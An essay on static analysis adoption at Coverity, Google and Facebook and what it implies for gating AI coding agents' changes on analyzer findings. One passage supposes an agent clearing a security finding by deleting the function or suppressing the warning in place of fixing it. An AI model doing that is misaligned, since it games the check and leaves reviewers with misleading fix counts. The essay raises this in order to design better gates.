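# What industrial static analysis adoption teaches about gating AI coding agents

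## What a static analyzer reports and where a gate can act on it

A static analyzer is a program that examines source code without running it and reports possible flaws. Software companies have run analyzers on their developers' code for some twenty years, mostly leaving a person to decide what to do about the reports. Many companies now also let coding agents write code. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the store of a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands over many steps with little supervision. A gate is a check that a change must pass before it merges into the code that everyone else builds on. A company that uses agents has to decide which of the analyzer's reports may stop an agent's change at the gate. If every report can stop a change, agents will rewrite working code to remove flaws that do not exist. If none can, an insecure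 change will merge whenever the agent and the reviewer both pass over the report.

### From source code to a finding

An analyzer has many rules, each checking for one kind of flaw. When code matches a rule, the analyzer reports a finding that gives the rule, the file and line, and a message. The Python function below looks up a customer's orders and contains a very common flaw.

```python
def find_orders(request):
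    name = request.GET["customer"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
```

The function inserts the visitor's input directly into the text of a database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the query selects everybody's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the database language SQL. The fix is to pass the name separately, as in `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", [name])`. The database library then treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

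Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, catches the flaw with a pattern rule, *B608*, which flags strings that resemble SQL statements and that the program assembles from parts. The rule would flag the line that builds `query` even if `name` were a constant defined just above, which no attacker could change. Bandit reports these findings with low confidence.

Taint analysis follows the data instead. In the documentation for Semgrep, another analyzer, untrusted data enters at a source and spreads through assignments and function calls. The analyzer reports a finding if the data reaches a dangerous function, called the sink, without passing through code that checks or cleans it. In the example, the source is `request.GET`, the sink is `cursor.execute`, and the data passes through `name` and `query`. GitHub's analyzer, CodeQL, also uses taint analysis. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled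 sources* documents its rule for this flaw, which has a security severity of 8.8 and the precision label "high". GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) explains how data-flow analysis can exclude queries made only of fixed text, since they contain no user input.

Tracing data through a program takes more analysis than matching patterns in its code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Bandit, which checks a program's syntax tree, with CodeQL, which loads the code into a database and then traces data across functions. This tracing, called taint analysis, also needs a model of the libraries the data passes through. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a CodeQL bug report on GitHub, a user complained that Bandit had flagged a query and CodeQL had not. The CodeQL team replied that building a suspicious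 string is harmless unless user-controlled data enters the string and the string reaches a place that executes it. But the team also conceded that CodeQL had not flagged the query at least partly because it had no model of DataFrames, the tables of the widely used Pandas library. CodeQL's stricter definition of the flaw therefore spares developers some false alarms, but CodeQL can miss a real flaw when its library models are incomplete.

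Some flaws escape both methods. Lunghi and colleagues list business logic errors and missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect. For example, the repaired `find_orders` still selects the orders of any customer whose name a visitor types, and neither of the two SQL rules reports this.

### Counting right and wrong findings

A false positive is a finding that reports a flaw the code does not have. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured both on 1,080 programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. Reviewers read every program and judged 39% of them insecure, and the researchers compared those judgements with the output of CodeQL and Semgrep. Scaled down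 to 100 programs, 39 insecure and 61 secure, the results are roughly as follows. The percentages come from the full set, so they differ slightly from what the rounded counts would give.

| Analyzer | Insecure, flagged | Secure, flagged (false positives) | Insecure, missed | Secure, not flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 13 | 7 | 26 | 54 | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep | 21 | 19 | 18 | 42 | 52% | 54% |
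| Both flag it | 12 | 4 | 27 | 57 | 76% | 30% |

A gate that blocked every program with a CodeQL finding would block 7 secure programs and let 26 insecure ones through. Switching to Semgrep would catch 8 more insecure programs but also block 12 more secure ones. Blocking only the programs that both analyzers flag would reduce the number of secure programs blocked to 4, but the gate would then miss more than two thirds of the insecure programs.

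Precision also depends on how many of the programs are insecure. Here 39 of the 100 were, so an analyzer that flagged programs at random would reach 39% precision, and Semgrep's 52% is only modestly better. If a better model wrote only 10 insecure programs in 100, and CodeQL kept its recall and still flagged the same fraction of secure programs, it would flag about 3 insecure programs and 10 secure ones. Its precision would drop to about a quarter with no change to the analyzer. The reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, so some of the "secure" programs may have other flaws, which could change all these figures.

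Few companies can have experts check whether every finding is correct. Developers' responses to findings are easier to count, and Google based its central measure on them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an effective false positive as a finding on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the finding was correct.

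A correct finding can therefore count as an effective false positive. A book chapter by Google on its analyzers describes a Java rule that flagged calls passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. Developers reported every week that the rule was wrong, because their text had as many placeholders as arguments. The rule was right, because the function accepts only the placeholder `%s` and they had used others. The reports stopped once the team rewrote the message to explain this. Conversely, Google does not count a mistaken finding as an effective false positive if the developer rewrites the line anyway because the new version reads better.

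The fix rate, or action rate, is the share of reported findings that the recipient resolves. It tends to rise as effective false positives fall, and both depend on the recipient as much as on the analyzer. A developer who disbelieves a finding leaves the code alone, but Lunghi and colleagues found that language models tend to follow the analyzer even when the finding contradicts the task. With a model as the recipient, the fix rate can therefore look excellent while the analyzer produces as many false positives as before, and each one may now lead the model to change working code.

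### The points at which a finding can arrive

Between the first line of a change and the finished product there are six places to deliver a finding.

- During generation, while the model is still writing. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each completed line. When it reported something, their program discarded the code from the flagged part onward, put the finding into the model's input and let the model continue. Analysis has to be very fast here, which rules out CodeQL.
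- After an edit. Human developers see such findings in their editor, where Google wants results in less than a second. An agent can get them by running the analyzer as one of its commands.
- At compile time, as an error that stops the build. Google admits a rule here only if it produces no effective false positives, and it shows no compiler warnings at all, having found that developers ignore them.
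- At review of the change, as a comment beside the lines concerned. This is diff-time reporting, after "diff", the list of lines that a change adds and removes. The analyzer can take several minutes and has the whole change to work on, and Google accepts up to 10% effective false positives.
- As a block on merging, when the change is otherwise ready.
- In a batch run after merging, when the analyzer goes through the whole codebase and someone hands out the resulting list. Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the findings that reached them in this way and over 70% of those that the same analyzer reported at review.

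Running checks earlier is not always better because, as Google points out, some rules misfire on unfinished code. For example, a rule against unused functions will flag a function whose author has not yet written the calls to it.

### How a finding reaches an agent

An agent's session starts with a task in ordinary language and a copy of the repository. The model searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits some, and runs commands such as the project's tests. The output of each command goes back into the model's input as text, and the model then chooses its next step. At the end it commits the change and, in most set-ups, opens a pull request to propose merging it.

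Findings reach an agent the same way as any other output. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), agents fetched a commercial checker's findings through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside tools. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent had one more.

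GitHub has built a similar loop into its Copilot coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), CodeQL analyzes the agent's new code, other checks look for vulnerable dependencies and leaked passwords or keys, and the agent tries to resolve the findings before it finishes the pull request. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends the checks to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The checks are on by default, but administrators can switch individual ones off, for example if CodeQL runs slowly (GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). Customers can also assign findings in older code to Copilot, singly or in bulk, and Copilot opens a draft pull request with the repairs (GitHub, 2025).

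If an agent had written `find_orders`, the analyzer would flag the `cursor.execute` line, and the obvious fix would be to pass `name` as a parameter. The agent could also clear the finding by deleting the function or by suppressing it, which means marking the finding so that the analyzer stops reporting it while the code behaves as before. A fix rate based only on whether the finding has disappeared would count all three as fixes.

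### Advice, blocks and the people who act on them

In the loop just described, the finding is advice. GitHub promises that the agent will attempt a repair, but the attempt can fail. Blocking a merge requires a separate setting. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* describes a rule that prevents a merge when a required analyzer reports a finding of a chosen severity, is still running its analysis, or has not been configured for the repository. For security findings, the administrator can choose "None", "Critical", "High or higher", "Medium or higher" or "All".

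The SQL injection in the example has a severity of 8.8, which is high but just short of critical on the usual ten-point scale, so a gate set to "Critical" would let it through. The gate also blocks a change only if all the lines that the finding identifies are part of that change. A change that feeds a visitor's input into an old, untouched query may therefore pass.

Google similarly separates advisory findings from blocking ones. Developers may ignore an analyzer's comments during code review, so teams can add a pre-commit check that rejects any change with open findings in a given category.

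In either case, an agent, a reviewer or a security specialist has to act on the finding, and each has something different to lose. Interrupting the agent does little harm, but it may break working code in response to a false positive. The reviewer is often the first person to read an agent's change and has limited attention. At Google, a reviewer can send a finding back to the author with one click on "Please fix", and an author who wants to ignore a finding has to convince the reviewer. Security specialists are few, and those at Google ask to see every instance of a problem across the codebase. Google also notes that reviewers may tolerate a much higher rate of false positives from rules that find critical security flaws.

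There are four views on how a company should set its gate. The first, which grew out of the experience of Google and of the analyzer company Coverity, is to report few findings and keep false alarms rare, because every wasted finding makes developers less likely to read the next. The second, which Facebook's practice supports, is to tolerate more false alarms when the problem is more severe, so a rule against leaks of private data may raise many more than a rule about style. The third, a newer proposal, is to give agents noisier findings than developers get, on the ground that repeated false alarms don't lead a model to ignore findings and it can check a doubtful one for a few cents. The fourth is that static findings alone should not decide a merge, because analyzers miss too many insecure programs and flag too many secure ones. On this view, a gate also needs tests, attempted exploits or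 human judgement.

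## The case for few and precise findings: Coverity and Google

The argument for reporting few findings is that developers stop reading an analyzer's list if the first few findings turn out to be false, or true but trivial. They have other work to do, checking a single finding can mean reading several functions, and they expect the rest of the list to be no better. They then miss the real flaws further down. On this view, an analyzer that reports 60 findings, 50 of them worth acting on, can get more flaws fixed than one that reports 200, 100 of them worth acting on, because developers will finish only the shorter list. A company should therefore withhold the findings it doubts, even though some of them are real.

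Coverity's engineers concluded that a static analyzer should report few and precise findings after selling one to hundreds of companies. Google's engineers reached the same conclusion after failing three times to get their own developers to use one.

### Coverity's thresholds

In 2002, the company Coverity began selling an analyzer its founders had built as academic researchers. By the end of 2009, it had about 700 customers with a combined total of more than a billion lines of code. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) wrote that a tool easily runs into problems when more than 30% of its findings are false. People ignore the tool, and the true bugs get lost among the false ones. Coverity aimed to keep false findings below 20% for its "stable" rules. When its engineers had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to catching more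 bugs.

These thresholds come from experience with customers, and the article gives no data to support them. A company that depends on licence sales learns quickly what drives customers away, but it also has a reason to prefer a product that is pleasant to use over one that finds more flaws.

The order of the findings mattered as well as their average accuracy. If the first three or so were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. The risk was greatest in Coverity's sales trials, when an engineer ran the analyzer on a customer's code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, with no time to pick out the good ones. A silly false positive did extra damage because an expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's company, and the champion's rivals would gladly ridicule the mistake.

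### True findings that users call false

Customers rejected some correct findings. In one trial the analyzer found a use-after-free, meaning that the program kept using memory after releasing it. The developer replied that this was fine because the program had not requested any new memory in between. Another developer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array and, after a heated argument, proposed that they agree to disagree.

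Bessey and colleagues trace this to a change in who uses the analyzer. In a research laboratory its users are the people who built it, while users in a company often know little about how it works and have little interest in learning. To check a finding they must repeat the analysis by hand, and it is easier to call the finding false. Each time they do so, they trust the tool less and become quicker to dismiss the next difficult finding. Coverity's engineers had once expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but they gave up that hope because greater accuracy does not help when a user does not understand a true finding.

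Bessey and colleagues responded by dropping analyses whose results were hard to explain. For many years they left out rules for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The analyzer could find these errors fairly easily, but many users could not understand the explanations. The analysis that removes false positives could be more complex because users never see the findings it removes, and it became far more sophisticated than anything in the original research tool.

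### Results that change between versions

Customers also wanted the list of errors to stay the same from run to run, even when they changed their code or upgraded the analyzer. At one company, version 2.4 reported about 2,400 errors, and over time the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. Then the company upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the staff's work and because the old version had missed so much. Managers want to show their superiors a falling error count, but a better analyzer raises it. Some customers never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before a release, most often at companies that used the analyzer to decide whether a release could go out.

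Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release. It therefore ruled out techniques that relied on randomness and used time limits only as a last resort, because both can produce different findings from the same code. Users were also annoyed when errors they had already inspected disappeared, even if the new version found many more.

When the first run produced more than about a thousand findings, many customers independently decided to record them and fix only new ones. Bessey and colleagues thought this was more rational than it looks, because any change to code that has run untouched for years may break it.

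### How false positives pile up

A list of findings can also get worse while the analyzer stays the same. Andy Chou, who later co-wrote the Coverity article, pointed out in *False Positives Over Time* (2005) that developers fix the real defects and tend to leave the false positives in the code, so the false positives accumulate.

Suppose an analyzer reports 100 new findings a month and 20 of them are false, which is at the limit of Coverity's target. The developers fix all 80 real defects before the next month's run and do nothing about the false ones.

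| Month | New, real | New, false | False, left from earlier months | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 12 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 75% |

The share of false findings on the list passes 30%, Coverity's danger mark, in the second month. After a year, three in four findings are false, even though the analyzer is as accurate as it was at the start and the developers have done everything they should.

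Chou listed six remedies for false positives, most of which depend on developers. They can suppress a false positive with a comment, but Coverity's customers would not do so until the tool had proved itself. They can rewrite the code until the analyzer stops reporting it, which customers usually refused to do. They can mark the finding as false in the analyzer's database, but the analyzer must then recognise the same finding after the surrounding code changes, and customers strongly disliked seeing dismissed findings return. They can correct the assumption that misled the analyzer, which many found hard to understand. Ranking findings by how likely they are to be real leaves developers to decide where to stop, and they feared missing bugs as much as they hated false positives. The simplest remedy is to turn off the noisy rule, but this also loses the real bugs it would have found.

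### Evidence that false positives cost attention

In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (2009), Guo and Engler tested the claim about trust using 2,125 findings that Coverity's analyzer had produced on the Linux kernel in 2006 and 2007. (Engler was also an author of the Coverity article.) They looked at which findings developers had examined and classified. Developers examined 67% of the findings in a file if they had marked a finding there as a true bug in the previous scan, and 56% if they had marked one as false.

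Across all rules, the share of findings that developers examined fell only slightly, from 63% in the first scan to 59% in later scans. It fell much more for the two rules with the highest false positive rates, from 72% for each to 37% and 41%. One of these rules detects use of a resource after the program has released it, so developers were skipping a larger share of findings about a type of flaw that can be serious.

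The evidence is mixed. Attention to the rule with the third-highest rate of false positives rose from 36% to 43%, although that rule had only 42 findings. When nobody had examined any of a file's findings in the previous scan, developers examined just 50% in the next one, a lower share than after a false positive. This was also not an experiment, and developers may have tired of the effort as well as the errors, because some of the noisy rules required them to read several functions to decide whether a finding was right. Still, a fall from 72% to about 40% in just the two noisiest rules is what one would expect from the Coverity account.

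### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google began with FindBugs, a free analyzer from the University of Maryland that looks for error patterns in compiled Java code. In 2006 a small team ran it every night over the whole codebase and put the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but according to Sadowski and colleagues, few developers looked at the dashboard, which was outside their usual work and mixed new findings with old ones.

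The team then sorted the new findings by hand each night and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 it also held a company-wide "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers worked through the FindBugs results. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 findings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those they reviewed.

False positives do not explain that gap, since the engineers had thought 44% of the findings they reviewed were worth a bug report. Google concluded that many of the findings were actual bugs, but that a significant share of those bugs were not important enough to fix. A correct finding can therefore still waste an engineer's time, which is why Google later counted effective false positives.

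For the third attempt, the team ran FindBugs on each change sent for review and posted the findings as comments. Developers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by FindBugs' own confidence. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Effective false positives had made developers lose confidence, and because each developer could set their own filters, two developers viewing the same change could see different findings. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the results often came late or out of date. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google used FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them had used it once. Google had also tried Coverity's analyzer, but it had largely fallen out of use.

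The three failures support the case for precision less directly than Google's later rules might suggest. The dashboard failed mainly because of where it was, and the Fixit because the findings were unimportant. The engineers blamed effective false positives for the loss of confidence only in the third attempt, which had other faults too.

### Compiler errors without false alarms

The approach that worked came from the Google team responsible for the C++ compiler Clang. Before turning on a new rule as a compiler error, the team ran it over the entire codebase and automatically fixed every existing violation.

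Another team built Error Prone to do the same for Java. Its first rule caught calls such as `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`, where the programmer has swapped the two arguments. The function checks whether its first argument is null. Here that argument is a string literal, which is never null, so the check passes even when `uid` is null.

To launch a rule, the Error Prone team runs it over the codebase and generates a fix for each violation. A program called Rosie splits the fixes into small changes, one per project, tests them and sends each to the people who own the code. Once the owners have approved all the changes, the team enables the rule as an error. Developers therefore never face the kind of backlog that enraged Coverity's customer when a new rule arrives. In a survey of developers who had received such a fix, 57% of respondents were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2%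 complained of busywork.

A mistaken compiler error stops a developer from building correct code, so Google bans effective false positives in these rules. Each rule must also be easy to understand, have an easy fix, and concern correctness rather than style. Even so, 162 people had contributed 733 rules to Error Prone by January 2018. Some catch errors that people easily overlook. For example, if a programmer changes a number in a common formula from 64 bits to 32, the program still compiles, but two parts of the formula cancel out and the number no longer affects the result. Google found and fixed 31 cases of this in code that had already passed review.

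### Tricorder and the 10% limit

Many serious flaws don't meet the standard for a compiler error, because the analyzer sometimes gets them wrong or the fix can't be automated. Google reports these during code review through Tricorder, a platform that runs many analyzers on each change.

Before a new analyzer goes live, its developers run it over existing code and check a sample of the findings by hand. Developers should see an actual issue in at least 90% of them. The findings must also matter, and they must not be extremely rare or very common, since a very common pattern is probably harmless. By default, Tricorder shows most findings only on changed lines. This solves most of Chou's problem, because an old false positive stays hidden until somebody edits that line.

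Google also removed all severity ratings from the findings. Before that, developers had hidden the results they disliked, and the teams behind the analyzers never heard about it. Once the ratings were gone, developers began to complain. One complaint revealed that a C++ style checker had also been running on Objective-C files, whose developers had hidden everything it reported.

Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. In 2015 Sadowski and colleagues had named Coverity as one of those companies, although Coverity's own engineers gave a target of less than 20%. The two companies also counted different things, false positives at Coverity and effective false positives at Google. The limit is a convention that has worked at Google, but nothing in its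 history shows that developers' attention would drop sharply at 12% or hold up better at 8%.

To keep to the limit, Google counts clicks. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a finding, authors can apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful", which also lets them file a bug against the analyzer. The not-useful rate is

"Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix").

Under Google's 2015 rules, an analyzer at 10% or more went on probation, and its developers had to show progress. Google might turn off an analyzer above 25% immediately. By 2018 the policy was to disable any analyzer above 10% until its developers had improved it, though Google rarely had to disable one permanently. An analyzer for Java documentation, for example, started on probation, and its developer brought the rate below 10%. A bug sent the rate up sharply in week 24 of 2014. The developer traced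 the cause through bug reports and click records and released a fix in week 33.

In January 2018, Tricorder analyzed about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks. That is a not-useful rate of about 3%, far below the limit.

This rate leaves out findings that developers silently ignore, so it differs from the share of effective false positives. In 2015 Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" and 48 a "Not useful". Most of the others were on unchanged lines and stayed hidden, but Google had no way to count how many findings developers saw. The clicks also undercount useful findings, because many developers fixed the code in their own editor before a reviewer could click anything. The clicks are good evidence that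 Tricorder annoys few people, but they do not measure the share of findings that developers act on.

Google teams that ask for findings to block commits commonly have their own very specific rules with no false positives, typically for a library or small programming language they maintain. General-purpose bug-finding rules mostly stay advisory.

### What happens to findings elsewhere

Researchers outside the two companies have found that developers leave most findings unfixed even when they use an analyzer by choice. In *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (2019), Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams followed 39,495 Coverity findings in five open-source projects that had used the analyzer for at least five years. They called a finding actionable if the developers removed it by changing the code.

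| Project | Actionable findings | Median days to fix | Marked as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 36.7% | 245 | 4.3% |
| Firefox | 48.4% | 124 | 7.4% |
| Samba | 27.4% | 39.5 | 2.5% |
| Kodi | 49.5% | 36 | 3.6% |
| oVirt engine | 31.3% | 96 | 44.0% |

In the median project, developers fixed 36.7% of the findings, and a fix took 96 days. The delay had little to do with the size of the fix, which typically changed about four lines in the affected file. Developers also did not fix findings faster when the analyzer rated them more severe, except slightly at Kodi.

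Developers marked a large share of findings as false only in the oVirt engine, the one Java project. In the other projects, most unfixed findings were not marked false. Some were still in the code when the study ended, and others had disappeared for reasons the researchers could not determine, possibly including an update to the analyzer. Many developers never record whether a finding is false, so the true share of false positives could be much higher than the table shows. The count of fixes is also rough, because the researchers assumed that a change to the right file at the right time was the repair. They checked 125 such changes by hand and found confirmation in the change descriptions for 91.

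Imtiaz and colleagues contrast their 36.7% with a rate of about 95% at Google. This probably overstates the difference, since Google's figure appears to be 100% minus its 5% not-useful rate, which leaves out findings that developers ignore. But these projects received findings from scans every few days, much as Google's developers had from FindBugs, and the outcome was similar.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company, for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including false positives and the large number of findings. One described a long FindBugs list as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen said the tools failed to explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it.

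The study covered only twenty people, all of whom had used analyzers, so it provides no evidence about developers who never tried one. It does support Coverity's point that an unexplained finding is nearly as bad as a false one. Some of the developers also said they could accept false positives and long lists if the tools presented them better. This suggests a different remedy, in which a company works on explaining findings before it starts withholding them.

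### The price of withholding

A withheld finding may be a real flaw, but nobody complains about it because nobody sees it. Bessey and colleagues observed that customers saw every false positive but noticed a missed error only if they had planted it as a test or already knew about it from an earlier failure. Google's click counts are skewed in the same way, because developers can click "Not useful" only on findings that appear. A company that tunes its rules on such feedback will gradually report fewer findings, whether or not that is the best policy.

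Google could tolerate many missed bugs because most of its code ran on its own servers, where it could easily replace a faulty version. In 2018 its widely used analyzers were simple and did not trace data between functions across the codebase. Sadowski and colleagues cited the work needed to reduce false positives as one reason for not building deeper ones. They also said the balance might be very different for aerospace or medical software. At the 2005 Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools, which included Chou's paper, Yichen Xie and colleagues had predicted that people would put up with a less usable tool wherever a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

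Some developers do tolerate false positives. A programmer writing on the blog Eyes Above The Waves (2017) recalled that every analysis project used to spend much of its effort on reducing them, but had since noticed people in various projects working through masses of reports in case a few were real bugs. The programmer was unsure why this had changed but guessed that developers had come to value the subtle bugs more. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that developers' tolerance depends on what they hope to find.

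### What the view assumes about readers

The case for few findings depends on how people use their attention. Reading a finding takes a developer's time even when the finding is false and therefore useless. Developers also judge new findings by their experience with earlier ones, as the kernel developers did when they stopped examining the two noisiest rules. They won't act on a finding they don't understand, so a correct finding with a poor explanation does as much harm as a false one. Google's managers typically did not require developers to use an analyzer, and Sadowski and colleagues found that developers were strongly inclined to ignore analyzers and took any false positive as a justification. Coding agents may differ from people in all these ways, but a developer who reviews an agent's change has the same limits as one who reviews a colleague's.

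## The case for letting severity set the tolerance: Facebook's Infer and Zoncolan

Google's 10% limit on review comments applies equally to a rule about documentation and a rule about leaked passwords. Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) instead accepted more false positives from a rule if the flaw it looks for could do more harm, and they sent the doubtful findings to people whose job includes reading them. They applied this policy to two analyzers. Infer looks for crashes, memory errors and concurrency errors, mainly in the company's phone apps. Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws in the website's code, which is more than 100 million lines of Hack, Facebook's own variant of PHP.

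### When a noisy rule is worth keeping

Reading a false finding costs somebody's time, while missing a flaw costs whatever damage the flaw does later. If p is the probability that a finding is real, L the cost of missing the flaw and c the cost of checking the finding, then reporting it pays when

p × L > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a finding takes half an hour. If a missed style problem wastes one hour, style findings have to be right more than half the time to be worth checking. If a missed leak of private data takes 500 hours to clean up, one real leak in 1,000 findings is enough to break even. When the time lost differs this much, a company that sets the same limit on false positives for all its rules will either publish useless style comments or miss serious leaks.

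In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues describe a scale of this kind. They accept few false positives from style rules, more from rules about crashes and slowdowns in the phone apps, and more still from rules about security and privacy. In *Mariana Trench* (2021), about Facebook's analyzer for Android apps, the company's engineers say they would rather see more potential issues even if more of them are false. They care about code paths that rarely occur in ordinary use but that an attacker could exploit.

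The harm from a missed bug also depends on how quickly the company can fix it. Facebook can replace faulty code on its own servers several times a day, much as Google can, but a fix to a phone app helps only the people who install the update. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, add that an error that would break only part of a web page will often crash an entire phone app.

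The inequality treats each finding separately, but readers don't judge findings in isolation. A finding that nobody reads prevents nothing, however large L is, and the Linux kernel developers lost interest even in a noisy rule about a potentially serious flaw. The acceptable noise therefore depends on the reader as well as the flaw. A security engineer searching for leaks expects to discard many findings, while a developer trying to finish a feature does not.

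### The same analyzer as a nightly list and at review

Facebook acquired Infer in 2013 when it bought Monoidics, the start-up that developed it. In 2014, according to the slides for Monoidics co-founder Peter O'Hearn's keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, Infer ran every night over the entire Android codebase and produced a list of issues. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and thought fewer than 20% of the findings were false, which would have met Coverity's target, but developers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned.

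The team then ran Infer on each change sent for review and posted its findings as comments beside the code. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the team believed that the analysis and its false positive rate were unchanged. When Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave Distefano and colleagues two explanations. The first was context switching. A developer who receives a finding about unrelated code has to stop working on the current problem, recall or learn how the other code works, and later return to the original problem. During review, the author is already thinking about the change and is there to discuss it. The second was relevance. It is hard to tell who should fix an old flaw, since the person who introduced it may have left the company, and even someone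 who knows the code may no longer work on it. A flaw in a new change is very probably relevant to the author of that change. Both explanations concern human developers and may not apply to coding agents.

The small number of assigned issues can't explain the difference. At a 70% fix rate, even 20 issues would have produced about 14 fixes. But other things changed besides the timing. The nightly list covered code already in use, perhaps for years without visible trouble, while the review comments concerned new flaws. Reviewers could also see when an author ignored a comment. And nobody checked every finding, so the share of false ones may also have differed between old and new code.

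This was a before-and-after comparison inside one company, so it can't show how much of the rise came from context switching, relevance or something else. A cleaner test would have held back a random half of the new findings and sent them to the same authors the next day. Good timing is also not enough, because Google's third attempt with FindBugs put findings into code review too, and it failed. Still, the episode shows that an analyzer can meet Coverity's standard of accuracy and have almost no effect.

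### How Infer checks a change in minutes

Comments at review are useful only if they arrive while the author and reviewers are still discussing the change. In 2015, a full analysis of the phone apps could take over four hours, far too long to repeat for each of the thousand or more changes developers submitted in a day.

Infer avoids the repetition by summarizing each function separately. Calcagno and colleagues write such a summary as {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, C will not cause any of the memory errors that Infer checks for, and if C finishes, condition Q will hold afterwards. This guarantee holds in a mathematical model that leaves out some features of real apps, such as several threads running at once. When Infer reaches a call to a function it has already summarized, it uses the summary instead of analyzing the function's code again. The full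 run each night stores summaries for the whole codebase, so when a change arrives, Infer needs to analyze only the functions that the change modifies and those that depend on them.

A flaw that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows what the summaries make possible.

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line calls a function that returns a time value, and the second reads a field of the result. The function sometimes returns null, meaning no value, and the program then crashes on the second line. The danger isn't visible in these two lines because the null comes from another function several calls further down. The complete explanation has 61 steps, but Infer can analyze the caller using only the summary of `X509_gmtime_adj`, which lists null among its possible results.

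In 2015, Facebook wanted Infer to comment within ten minutes on average. By 2019 the aim was 15 to 20 minutes, which included fetching the code, building it, and analyzing the versions before and after the change. Infer needs both versions because by default it reports only the issues that a change introduces. It identifies old issues by comparing hashes, each computed from the bug type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on the bug's location. An old flaw that has moved from line 200 to line 240 still has the same hash, so Infer doesn't show it to the author. The matching can fail when a developer renames a class or a file, and Infer then reports the old flaw as new.

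### Concurrency findings and a fix rate of 50%

Facebook's developers asked for the kind of concurrency rules that Coverity had long left out. In 2016 the Infer team was developing an analysis for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it. Engineers on the Android app's News Feed heard about the project when they were about to make parts of their sequential code run concurrently, which could introduce races in hundreds of classes. The Infer team had planned to launch in a year, but it gave up on proving that code was free of races and quickly built a simpler analyzer, RacerD.

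By March 2018 developers had dealt with more than 2,500 of RacerD's findings, but the fix rate was only about 50%. Distefano and colleagues report that developers still valued the findings because concurrency errors are difficult to debug. They present this as a case where a more serious kind of bug justifies a lower fix rate. The developers also had an immediate use for the findings, which Coverity's customers often lacked. Each finding came with the full call chains leading to both conflicting memory accesses.

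*RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) counted a finding as fixed only if the developer dealt with it before merging the same change, so a fix rate of 50% does not mean that half the findings were false. Some developers made the repair in a later change. In other cases the cause lay in a framework that another team owned, and the developer was right to leave it alone.

Blackshear and colleagues estimated RacerD's false positive rate by comparing it with a rule that flags values a C++ program stores but never uses. In theory this rule is never wrong, yet developers fixed only 70% of its findings before merging. They took the other 30% as the share that developers leave unfixed for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They subtracted that share from the 50% of RacerD findings that went unfixed, which left an estimated false positive rate of about 20%.

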